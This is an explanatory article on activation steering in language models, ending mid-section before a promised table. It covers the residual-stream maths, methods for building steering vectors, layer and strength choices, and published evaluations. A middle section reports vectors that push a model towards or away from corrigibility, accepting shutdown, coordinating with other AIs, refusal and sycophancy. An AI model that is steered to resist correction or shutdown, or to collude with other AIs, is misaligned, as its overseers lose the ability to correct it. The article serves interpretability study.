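# Activation steering: controlling a language model by adding, scaling and conditionally applying directions in its residual stream

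## What it means to add a vector to the residual stream

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights, the parameters learned in training, stay the same. In the simplest version, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the input of one layer and lets the rest of the computation proceed. For example, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the unmodified model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With a vector computed from the words "Love" and "Hate" added, it continued with a declaration of love.

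### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict how a text continues one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains that GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the start of the residual stream, a vector for each token that every later layer takes as input and adds to. The value of that vector at a given layer is an activation.

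Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part moves information between tokens, but never from a later token to an earlier one. In "The capital of France is", it can copy information from the vector for "France" into the vector for "is". The MLP part works on each token's vector separately, multiplying it by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. Both parts add their results to the stream rather than overwriting it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) writes the standard update as x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l), where F_l is the function layer l computes. It also studies newer designs with several parallel residual streams, where steering requires first choosing a stream.

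*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the residual stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing of its own. Anything added to it stays there for all later layers unless one of them deletes it by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Steering relies on this additive structure. A vector from outside is added to the stream exactly as a layer's output is, and the sum does not record where each term came from.

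After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary (together, the "unembedding"). Each comparison gives a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. A sampling procedure uses these probabilities to pick the next token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

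### Lengths, angles and normalisation

The comparison at the end is a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of its dot product with itself. Both vectors have norm 5. Dividing the dot product by the two norms gives the cosine of the angle between them, 24/25 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The projection of a onto b is the part of a that lies along b. It equals 0.96 × (4, 3) = (3.84, 2.88), and the remainder of a, (−0.84, 1.12), is perpendicular to b.

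Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. For example, (3, 4) has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so it becomes (−1, 1) before the learned scale and shift. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm, which needs less computation because it doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries instead. For (3, 4) the root mean square is √12.5, about 3.54, and the result is (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the input to (6, 8) also doubles the divisor, so the output does not change. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

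In GPT-2, each layer takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input and leaves the stream itself unscaled. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) writes this arrangement, called Pre-LN, as X + A(Norm(X)), where X is the stream and A is the layer's computation. An added vector therefore stays in the stream at full size, but its influence on the next layer depends on how long the activation already was.

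### The edit itself

The basic intervention is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector and α, the steering coefficient, sets the strength and sign. With α = 0 the model is unmodified. The edit happens during the forward pass, the single run from tokens to next-token probabilities. A few lines of code stop the run at the boundary between two layers, replace h with h′, and let the remaining layers continue.

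The added vector then affects the logits in two ways. It stays in the stream through the final layer and, leaving aside the final normalisation, directly adds αv·u to the logit of each token whose unembedding vector is u. It also changes the inputs to every later layer, and so those layers' outputs, including at later tokens that attend to the edited one. This second effect has no short formula because it passes through nonlinear functions. For small α, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) approximates the new logits as the old ones plus αJv, where the matrix J records how much each logit responds to a small change in each entry of h. J differs from prompt to prompt. A fixed vector can work in many contexts (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026, *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*), but its effect depends on the activation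 it is added to and on the layers that follow.

A toy case with only the direct route shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "awful", (0.6, 0.6) for "fine" and (0, 1) for "lovely". The activation before steering is h = (2, 1), and the steering vector is v = (−1, 1).

| α | h′ | Logits: awful, fine, lovely | Probabilities: awful, fine, lovely |
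|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (3, 0) | 3.0, 1.8, 0.0 | 74%, 22%, 4% |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2.0, 1.8, 1.0 | 46%, 37%, 17% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5, 1.8, 1.5 | 30%, 40%, 30% |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1.0, 1.8, 2.0 | 17%, 37%, 46% |

At α = 1, the most likely token has changed from "awful" to "lovely". The logit of "fine" stays the same at every α because its vector is perpendicular to v. At α = 0.5, "fine" is the most likely token because the logit of "awful" has already fallen below it and the logit of "lovely" has not yet risen above it. A final RMSNorm without learned scales would divide all three logits by the same positive number, which changes the probabilities but not their order.

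Other methods of controlling a model intervene elsewhere than the residual stream. A prompt changes the input tokens, from which the model's own layers produce a different h. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and hence the function F_l that each layer computes on every input. Decoding methods act after the forward pass, adjusting the token probabilities or how a token is chosen from them. Steering can overlap with fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues describe their vectors as "virtual bias terms", and an engineer who wanted the same αv at every token of every prompt could store it permanently as a bias in the layer. In practice, though, steering lets the user change v and α, or drop them, between requests.

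### Why a direction should correspond to a concept

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual reason for expecting a single vector to exist for something like politeness. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the idea's current popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which held that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. On this view, the size of an activation's projection onto the politeness direction measures how much politeness is present.

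If the model represents politeness as a direction d of length 1, and h·d measures how polite the stream h is, then adding αd raises that reading by exactly α, because (h + αd)·d = h·d + α. For any direction e perpendicular to d, (h + αd)·e = h·e, so that reading doesn't change. Later layers start by applying a linear map to the (normalised) stream, and any layer that responds to d receives the higher value. Steering politeness without changing unrelated concepts requires a further assumption, set out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), that concepts which do not logically interfere with one another have perpendicular directions under a suitable definition of the dot product. Even then, if h′ = h + αd is longer than h, normalisation slightly shrinks every other reading in the copy that the next layer receives.

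How far the hypothesis holds depends on the version, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues separate a strong form, in which all features are linear, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has many supporting cases but is close to unfalsifiable, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as one of the nonlinear features. The survey recommends limiting each claim to one feature, in one model, at one location, on one dataset. An experiment with a model trained on the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. A linear classifier applied to the model's activations distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones from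 "your" stones with 99%.

Steering only requires that the behaviour in question be represented linearly at the layer being edited. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) points out that where this fails, the effect of moving in a straight line becomes hard to predict. If the activations for weekdays form a circle, for example, the straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts through the interior, where no day's activation lies. The proofs that Lee and colleagues review derive linear structure from the way models predict tokens, but they cover only the last layer. Experiments mostly find that linear edits work best in the middle of the network, and nobody has a settled explanation for the mismatch.

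### What a successful edit shows

Suppose that adding v makes a model's answers more polite, and more so as α grows. Because this is an intervention, it supports the causal claim that moving the activation along v changes the output on the prompts tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call such a vector a "control handle". The experiment does not show that the model has an internal politeness variable, that it normally computes with that variable, or that v is that variable. The vector may mix several concepts, or change the output through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

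A steering vector v may also be one of many that have nearly the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath show this algebraically. If J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the residual stream and Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the logits to first order, so we cannot distinguish them from the model's behaviour alone. Their experiments, on five traits such as formality and sentiment in a Llama and a Qwen model, are less convincing. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to v barely changed the trait scores, but that vector may be very short compared with v. They also report two sentiment vectors for Llama, built by different methods, that give nearly the same scores although their cosine similarity is −0.54. If the part of the second vector perpendicular to the first had no effect, the second vector should push sentiment the opposite way. The scores may be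 similar because neither vector changed them much.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) begin *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with a case where an edit writes a value that the model then uses. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track the state of a small puzzle and write it down after every move. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they edited the activation to encode the opposite value and left the printed token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited value on 80% of test items in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they swapped the upcoming move for a different one, the model's prediction changed to match.

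They then ran a similar test on function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task from examples. Qwen had to turn present-tense verbs into past tense, and Llama had to translate English into Spanish. The examples in each test prompt were scrambled, so the model needed help to identify the task. For comparison, the researchers also copied in activations from a correctly ordered prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The steering vector produced 54% of the effect of this copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

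If the vector worked by recreating the model's own task state at that layer, copying the correct activation at that layer alone should have worked too, but this achieved less than 2%. Shrinking the steering vector to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts was just as ineffective. The vectors that worked were 77 times longer than the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times longer in Llama. In Qwen, three other structured directions of the same length did slightly better than the intended one. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and they edited only the final token, so the natural task state may well be elsewhere. Their result leaves open how steering usually works, but it shows that one can't infer a natural representation from a successful edit.

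### From word arithmetic to 2023

This kind of vector arithmetic predates the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding a male-to-female vector to "king" gives a vector near "queen". The pattern did not hold consistently. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of such analogies and below 30% on a larger benchmark. Image generation researchers found similar directions, including one that corresponds to smiling faces.

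*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019; ICLR 2020) brought the idea to text generation. It paired an unmodified GPT-2 with a small separate model of the desired attribute, either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier. At each new token, the method computed how to change GPT-2's stored attention keys and values (the record of earlier tokens used by attention) to make the attribute more likely, and changed them in three to ten small steps. Further terms kept the output close to the original model's so that it stayed fluent. Setting the strength to zero gave back the original model. The drawback was that every token required new gradient computations.

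Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced adding a fixed vector to the hidden states in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They froze GPT-2 and used gradient descent to find, for each sentence, a vector that would make the model produce that sentence exactly. This worked almost perfectly in the middle layers, even for long sentences and even when they added the vector only at the first step. The recovered sentences scored above 99 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap, compared with 34 at the embedding layer and 7 just before the output.

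In the same paper, Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant-review sentences, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added multiples of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. This method became central to later work. "The desserts were very bland" was unchanged at a multiple of 1.0 and became "very tasty" at 1.5. When they subtracted the difference instead, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive at 1.5 and turned into "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.0. Each sentence's vector still had to be found by optimisation. In 2023 Turner and colleagues removed that requirement with Activation Addition, which takes the steering vector directly from the model's activations on a pair of prompts.

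## Building the vector and choosing where to add it

The usual way to build a steering vector is to run the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that lack it, and subtract the average activations. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a physics paper that applies the idea to a model of particle collisions, describes this difference of means as the most common method for language models. The steps are:

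1. Write contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair should differ in the target behaviour and as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on every text and record the residual stream at a chosen layer, often at the last token.
3. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each pair, and average the differences.
4. Pick a layer by steering at each candidate layer and measuring the effect on questions kept aside for the purpose.
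5. Pick the tokens to edit, for example the start of the prompt or every token of the answer.
6. Generate text with αv added at that layer and those tokens.

In code, this looks roughly as follows:

```
# build the vector
diffs = []
for positive, negative in contrast_pairs:
    h_pos = run(model, positive).stream[layer][last_token]
    h_neg = run(model, negative).stream[layer][last_token]
    diffs.append(h_pos - h_neg)
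v = mean(diffs)

# use it
def edit(h, is_answer_token):
    return h + alpha * v if is_answer_token else h

with hook(model.layers[layer], edit):
    answer = generate(model, prompt)
```

A hook is the piece of code that makes the edit between two layers.

The average difference between the activations of paired texts equals the difference between their average activations, so pairs aren't strictly necessary. *Selective Steering* (2026) defines the vector for two separate sets of prompts as the mean activation over the positive set minus the mean over the negative set. Pairing helps because anything the two texts share, such as the question, cancels out. If unpaired sets differ in topic, that difference ends up in the vector.

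### Activation Addition: a single pair

Turner and colleagues used one contrast pair per vector, such as "Love" and "Hate". They put a space before each word, because GPT-2's tokenizer treats "weddings" with a leading space as one token but splits "Weddings" into three. They padded the shorter prompt with spaces until both had the same number of tokens, ran the model on each, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at each position, which gave one vector per token. They multiplied these vectors by a coefficient and added them to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at the first token.

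The layer and coefficient were found by trial, usually by searching layers 6 to 24 and coefficients 3 to 20. Adding the vectors at later tokens had a stronger effect, but adding them at the last token reliably broke the syntax. The choice of negative prompt, which is subtracted to form the vector, also mattered. With "Love" minus a blank prompt, GPT-2-XL still continued "I hate you because" with an insult.

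The researchers' running example was a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt. Added to GPT-2-XL with a coefficient of 1, it worked even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6, and became less effective after that. At layer 6, over 90% of the completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% for the unsteered model. This test is easy to pass, because one word is enough and the researchers picked the prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", to give the model an opening to bring up weddings. Steering also made completions 5–20% more likely to be on topic for a range of other single-word topics, except "art", as judged by GPT-3.5. The wedding vector barely changed the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

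Turner and colleagues tested whether the method just amounts to adding an extra word to the prompt. They took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. This had almost no effect, whereas adding the difference recorded at layer 20 made the text abusive. Most of the vector's effect must therefore come from the processing in the layers between the embedding and layer 20.

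GPT-2-XL is a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and these results are now mostly of historical interest. They also carried over poorly to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1. Of five vectors the paper shows on that model, the ones for love and praise worked, but the ones for anger, the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, and not talking about people getting hurt did not.

### The claim to be state of the art

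Turner and colleagues also tested the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on two larger models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). On 1,000 prompts from a collection that tends to elicit toxic text, steering lowered the average toxicity score from .134 to .112 for OPT and from .114 to .108 for Llama 3. Another task was to continue a negative film review positively, or a positive one negatively. The researchers claim state-of-the-art success in the negative-to-positive direction.

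The main competing method was PREADD (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023), a decoding method. At each token, it runs the model with and without an added prefix, such as a sentence announcing very positive text, and amplifies the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities. In the table below, disfluency is the perplexity that a GPT-3 model assigns to the continuation, so higher values mean less predictable text.

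| Model and method | Success, positive to negative | Success, negative to positive | Disfluency, negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered (Turner and colleagues) | .175 | .445 | 9.4 |
| OPT with Activation Addition | .432 | .564 | 21.0 |
| OPT, unsteered (Pei and colleagues) | .168 | .141 | 49.6 |
| OPT with PREADD-S | .631 | .624 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | .138 | .417 | 6.1 |
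| Llama 3 with Activation Addition | .268 | .669 | 15.2 |

On OPT, PREADD-S beat Activation Addition in both directions. The .669 figure used to support the claim comes from a newer model that PREADD was never tested on.

PREADD's text looks much less fluent than Activation Addition's, with disfluency scores of 67.1 and 21.0, but most of that gap existed before steering. Unsteered OPT scored 49.6 in Pei and colleagues' experiments and 9.4 in Turner and colleagues', largely because of how they sampled. Pei and colleagues sampled from the full distribution over tokens, and Turner and colleagues only from the most likely tokens that together make up 30% of the probability. Relative to its own baseline, PREADD-S raised disfluency by about a third, while Activation Addition more than doubled it.

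The success rates are also hard to compare. When steering from negative to positive sentiment, PREADD-S gained 48 points over its baseline and Activation Addition gained 12, but the baselines are 30 points apart. The two groups used different sentiment classifiers, and Turner and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the lower baseline even with the other group's settings. The toxicity baselines differ too. PREADD-D reduced toxicity from .152 to .122 (20%) and Activation Addition from .134 to .112 (16%), so PREADD-D had the larger relative reduction but a slightly worse final score. The published numbers therefore don't support the claim for sentiment control on OPT, and ranking the methods would require a rerun with shared sampling settings and classifiers.

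### Contrastive Activation Addition: hundreds of pairs

A vector from a single pair picks up everything that happens to distinguish two particular prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour instead. Each pair was a two-option question followed by one of the answer letters. For corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected or changed by humans, one question asks whether the model consents to being changed to speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The vector at layer L is

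v = (1/|D|) Σ [a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋)]

where D is the set of questions, p is a question, c₊ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, c₋ is the other letter, and a_L is the activation at the position of the letter. Since the question is the same on both sides, only the effect of the letter remains. The difference between "A" and "B" as such also cancels if each is the target answer about half the time.

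The activation at a single answer letter can plausibly capture a trait like corrigibility, because the letter comes just before text that shows the trait. When the researchers forced the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to give a particular answer and let it continue, it typically justified that answer.

They steered the model by adding the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tried every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1, and the effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. A vector built at layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and worked better at some earlier ones, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They acknowledge that this comparison is imperfect because activation norms grow from layer to layer, so a fixed coefficient may suit some layers better than others.

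The table gives the results for the 13B model at layer 13, with and without a system prompt that asks for the behaviour or its opposite. Each number is the probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour, averaged over 50 test questions.

| Behaviour | No system prompt, α = −1, 0, +1 | Prompt for the behaviour, α = 0, +1 | Prompt against it, α = 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | .45, .57, .83 | .79, .93 | .53, .32 |
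| Hallucination | .42, .54, .78 | .52, .87 | .47, .42 |
| Survival instinct | .28, .35, .63 | .52, .78 | .26, .28 |
| Coordination with other AIs | .20, .22, .39 | .34, .54 | .22, .21 |
| Preference for immediate reward | .44, .49, .66 | .81, .94 | .43, .41 |
| Refusal | .56, .78, .86 | .95, .92 | .74, .41 |
| Sycophancy | .56, .63, .60 | .67, .63 | .60, .55 |

("Survival instinct" is a misleading label, since the system prompts and grading instructions treat acceptance of being shut down as the positive end.)

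The vector has a strong effect on corrigibility, moving the score by 38 points between −1 and +1 and adding 14 points to what the system prompt achieves. It has a weak effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding the vector and subtracting it both lower the sycophancy score, and with 50 questions a change of .03 may be noise. In five of the seven rows, adding the vector raises the score above that of the positive system prompt alone.

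A vector that strongly shifts multiple-choice answers may have little effect on free-text answers. In the 7B model, raising the refusal vector's coefficient from −1 to +1 increased the probability of the refusing letter from .42 to .89. But GPT-4 rated refusal in the model's free-text answers at 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62 out of 10 for coefficients of −1, 0 and +1. Over the same coefficients, free-text sycophancy ratings rose only from .26 to .58 to 1.26. The corrigibility vector worked in both settings, with free-text ratings of 2.30, 2.82 and 4.70. Fine-tuning on the same corrigibility questions, without any search for good training settings, gave a rating of 6.49, and adding the vector to the fine-tuned model raised it to 7.28.

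Panickssery and colleagues also checked general knowledge on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They cut each question down to two options, so guessing gives .50. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of .63, and the steered versions ranged from .57 to .65. The researchers concluded that steering has no significant effect, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average from .63 to .57, which removes almost half of the model's margin over guessing.

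Later work on newer models found the best layers at similar depths. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports layer 15 of 32 for Llama 3 8B and layer 29 of 80 for the 70B version. A reasonable search therefore starts between a third and a half of the way through the model. The best layer can still vary with the behaviour. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues' love vector was most effective at layer 6, but their conspiracy vector worked better at layer 23. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares four places to read and edit activations within a layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after each of the layer's two additions to the residual stream. The residual stream at the end of the layer tended to work best.

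### Means, principal components and centring

Other methods can turn the same activations into a direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The weight vector of a linear classifier trained to separate positive from negative activations also gives a direction.

Im and Li prove that adding the difference of means to each negative activation h₋ brings it closer, on average, to its positive partner h₊ than adding any other fixed vector v, as measured by the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². If d = h₊ − h₋, this average equals ‖mean(d) − v‖² plus the variance of d. The variance doesn't depend on v, so the minimum is at v = mean(d). The result holds for any data, but it doesn't imply that this v changes the model's answers more than any other, because it only concerns distances between activations.

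PCA can return a direction perpendicular to the one we want. For example, if two pairs have differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their mean, (2, 0), is the shift from negative to positive. Standard PCA first subtracts this mean, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and so returns (0, 1). *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, includes a variant that avoids this problem. It measures both activations of a pair from their midpoint, giving ±(1, 0.5) and ±(1, −0.5), and PCA on these four points returns (1, 0). PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, since v and −v describe the same line. *EasySteer* then chooses the sign so that the positive examples project further along v than the negative ones.

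In Im and Li's experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, the difference of means gave the highest accuracy on all seven multiple-choice datasets. On corrigibility it reached 90%, compared with 82% for the classifier and 68% for PCA on the differences. In free text it was best on only four of the seven, and the classifier's vector had more than three times as much effect on corrigibility as the difference of means.

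Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found that PCA on the differences worked slightly better than the difference of means. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with the best source texts for each method, PCA succeeded 83% of the time and the difference of means 79%. Vector length may explain why this result conflicts with Im and Li's. Im and Li shortened the PCA vectors to length 1 and allowed multipliers up to 3, but kept the difference of means at its natural length, so the PCA vectors may have been too weak. Ye and colleagues chose a range of strengths for each method separately. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Im and Li's plots for corrigibility also show a PCA direction nearly perpendicular to the one that separates the answers, as in the example above. The difference of means is the safer default because it can't fail in this way.

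With any method, it helps to look at the activations before steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 36 datasets, the separation between positive and negative activations predicted how reliable the vector would be.

Some behaviours, such as writing fantasy, have no obvious opposite whose activations could be subtracted. For these cases, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) averaged the activations on the target texts and subtracted the average on a sample of general training text. This works because activations share a large common offset from zero, which is unrelated to fantasy but dominates a plain average. When GPT-2-XL's vocabulary tokens were ranked by their dot product with each vector, the plain averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports all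 gave "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, fantasy gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and sports gave "victorious" and "triumph".

Centring also improved function vectors on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, rose from 29.2% to 45.7%, though it did not improve at some other layers. Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that subtracting an opposite prompt also removes the offset, which would help explain why "Hate" had to be subtracted from "Love".

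### How many examples

Hao and colleagues built vectors from increasing numbers of A/B questions for Llama 3 8B and 70B. The effect on new questions of the same kind stopped improving at around 80 to 100 pairs, and vectors from 160 pairs performed almost identically to vectors from all of the roughly 800.

Using few pairs to build the vector mainly harms the model's general ability. With a vector from a single pair, the MMLU score fell by 31% in the 8B model and 60% in the 70B model. With five pairs, the loss disappeared in the 8B model and shrank to 9% in the 70B model, where it stayed near 8% even with 89 pairs. Averaging over more pairs removes features specific to individual questions, but part of the loss in the 70B model evidently has another cause.

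More pairs don't help if the vector will be used on a different kind of text from the pairs. Hao and colleagues also wrote 540 questions closer to what users might ask, and the vectors made no obvious difference to behaviour on these at moderate strengths. Vectors built from a single pair of plain descriptions, such as one sentence about maximising control and another about deferring to humans, also did not transfer well to the A/B questions.

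### Which text and which token

Ye and colleagues studied this choice by varying only the source of the activations and keeping the intervention the same. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) towards 20 targets: mentioning things like coffee or dogs, adopting styles like anger or heavy emoji use, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. They used only 16 source prompts per target. An output counted as a success if a judge model found the target in it and the text was still readable. The table shows success rates averaged over the models and the vector-building methods.

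| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | .476 | .333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | .248 | .426 |
| Answer only | .216 | .198 |

Reading activations at the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, such as a request for emoji, before the model has written any, worked best. Collecting them from text that already shows the behaviour, such as emoji-heavy answers, worked worst, although it seems the natural choice. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in what the model is about to do rather than in what the text already contains.

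On 16 word tasks, such as giving the antonym of "big", vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included it. Such a task is finished once the answer appears, while an angry reply has to stay angry for several sentences. This may also explain why answer letters are a good source in Contrastive Activation Addition, since the model has chosen an answer by then but has not yet written a justification.

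The table's averages include methods that subtract nothing, so the advantage of stopping before the answer is less general than it appears. For the difference of means on Gemma, averaging over the instruction, question and answer scored slightly higher than using the last token of the prompt (.786 against .767), while using the answer alone scored .496 or less. For this standard method, including the instruction matters more than where the text stops.

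The choice of negative text matters at least as much. Ye and colleagues got their best vectors from what they call tail subtraction. For the target "dog", the positive text contains an instruction to write about dogs, three example answers, and a new question whose answer breaks off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The negative text contains only that last question and its unfinished answer. Both texts end in the same words, so the subtraction removes the local context and leaves the effect of the instruction and examples. Compared with ordinary negative examples, tail subtraction raised success with averaged vectors from .601 to .863 on Gemma, from .348 to .546 on Llama and from .584 to .725 on Qwen.

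These scores are the best from a grid of layers and strengths, so a single setting chosen in advance would do worse. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the scores themselves. When the researchers chose settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, reading the end of the prompt still beat averaging over answers by 20 to 29 points. Using answers alone also came last under a second, more lenient judge model, but by a smaller margin.

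### Running the edit

Building a vector takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues needed about five minutes per behaviour on one GPU, compared with ten minutes on two GPUs for fine-tuning. Choosing the layer takes more runs. Testing 32 layers at two coefficients on 50 questions means 3,200 forward passes, though with A/B questions each pass only has to produce one letter.

During generation, the edit is one vector addition per token. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the vector has 8,192 entries, which take up 16 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. Scaling and adding it takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 140 billion for the rest of the forward pass. The practical obstacle is getting access to the activations at the chosen layer, which commercial APIs generally don't allow, as Turner and colleagues noted.

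Text generation software normally stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that it processes each token only once. Activation Addition therefore makes its edit only while the model processes the prompt, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition makes one for every new token. The stored keys and values from later layers already reflect these edits, so setting α to zero halfway through an answer doesn't undo the earlier edits' influence on the rest.

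At 16-bit precision, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it has to be split across several GPUs, and the hook must work inside the split layers. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built such a system for Llama 3.1 70B on four 48-gigabyte GPUs. It adds the vector to the attention output and needs no extra forward passes. They report about 20 tokens per second, but they measured this while recording activations at every layer, which takes much more work than steering. The figure is also only a rough guide, because the caption of their throughput summary still contains a reminder to replace dummy values, and their steering results list layers 35 and 62 for an 8B model that has 32 layers.

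## Setting the strength: vector length, activation length and rotation

The effect of the steering coefficient α depends on the lengths of the steering vector and the activation, which both vary between layers and models. Suppose the steering vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the activation. With α = 10, it rotates an activation of length 100 by 5.7 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 10/100. It rotates an activation of length 400 by only 1.4 degrees, and a 5.7-degree rotation would need α = 40. The angle is a more informative measure of strength than α, because normalisation discards the activation's length before the next layer processes it.

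In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the activations grows by about 4.5% at each layer from 5 to 41, according to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. That makes the norm almost five times as large by the end of that range. The post's tentative explanation is that a layer can't easily delete old information, because its input is normalised, which hides how large a vector it would need to subtract. Writing new information slightly larger each time has a similar effect, since the old information becomes smaller in comparison. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, however, the norm falls over part of the network. *Selective Steering* reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 the norm grows fast in the early layers, is stable in the middle and rises steeply near the output.

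Steering vectors also differ in length. A difference of means is as long as the distance between the two groups' average activations. If everything at a later layer is four times as long, the difference of means is too, so the same α rotates the activation by the same angle. This no longer holds when a researcher rescales the vector to length 1, or builds it at one layer and adds it at another. A classifier's weights have no natural length. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, rescaled theirs so that α = 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two groups' averages along that direction.

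Coefficients from different papers therefore aren't comparable. Panickssery and colleagues used values between −1 and +1, while *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) used values up to 200.

### Six ways to apply the same vector

An example shows how the main options differ. Let the average activation be μ₋ = (2, 4) on the negative examples and (8, 4) on the positive ones. The difference of means is v = (6, 0), and the unit vector in its direction is d = (1, 0). The average activation norm at this layer is n = 8. The table shows the result of applying each method to two activations, (3, 4) and (6, 8). Both start at 53 degrees from d, but their lengths are 5 and 10. Each cell gives the new activation, its angle to d and its length.

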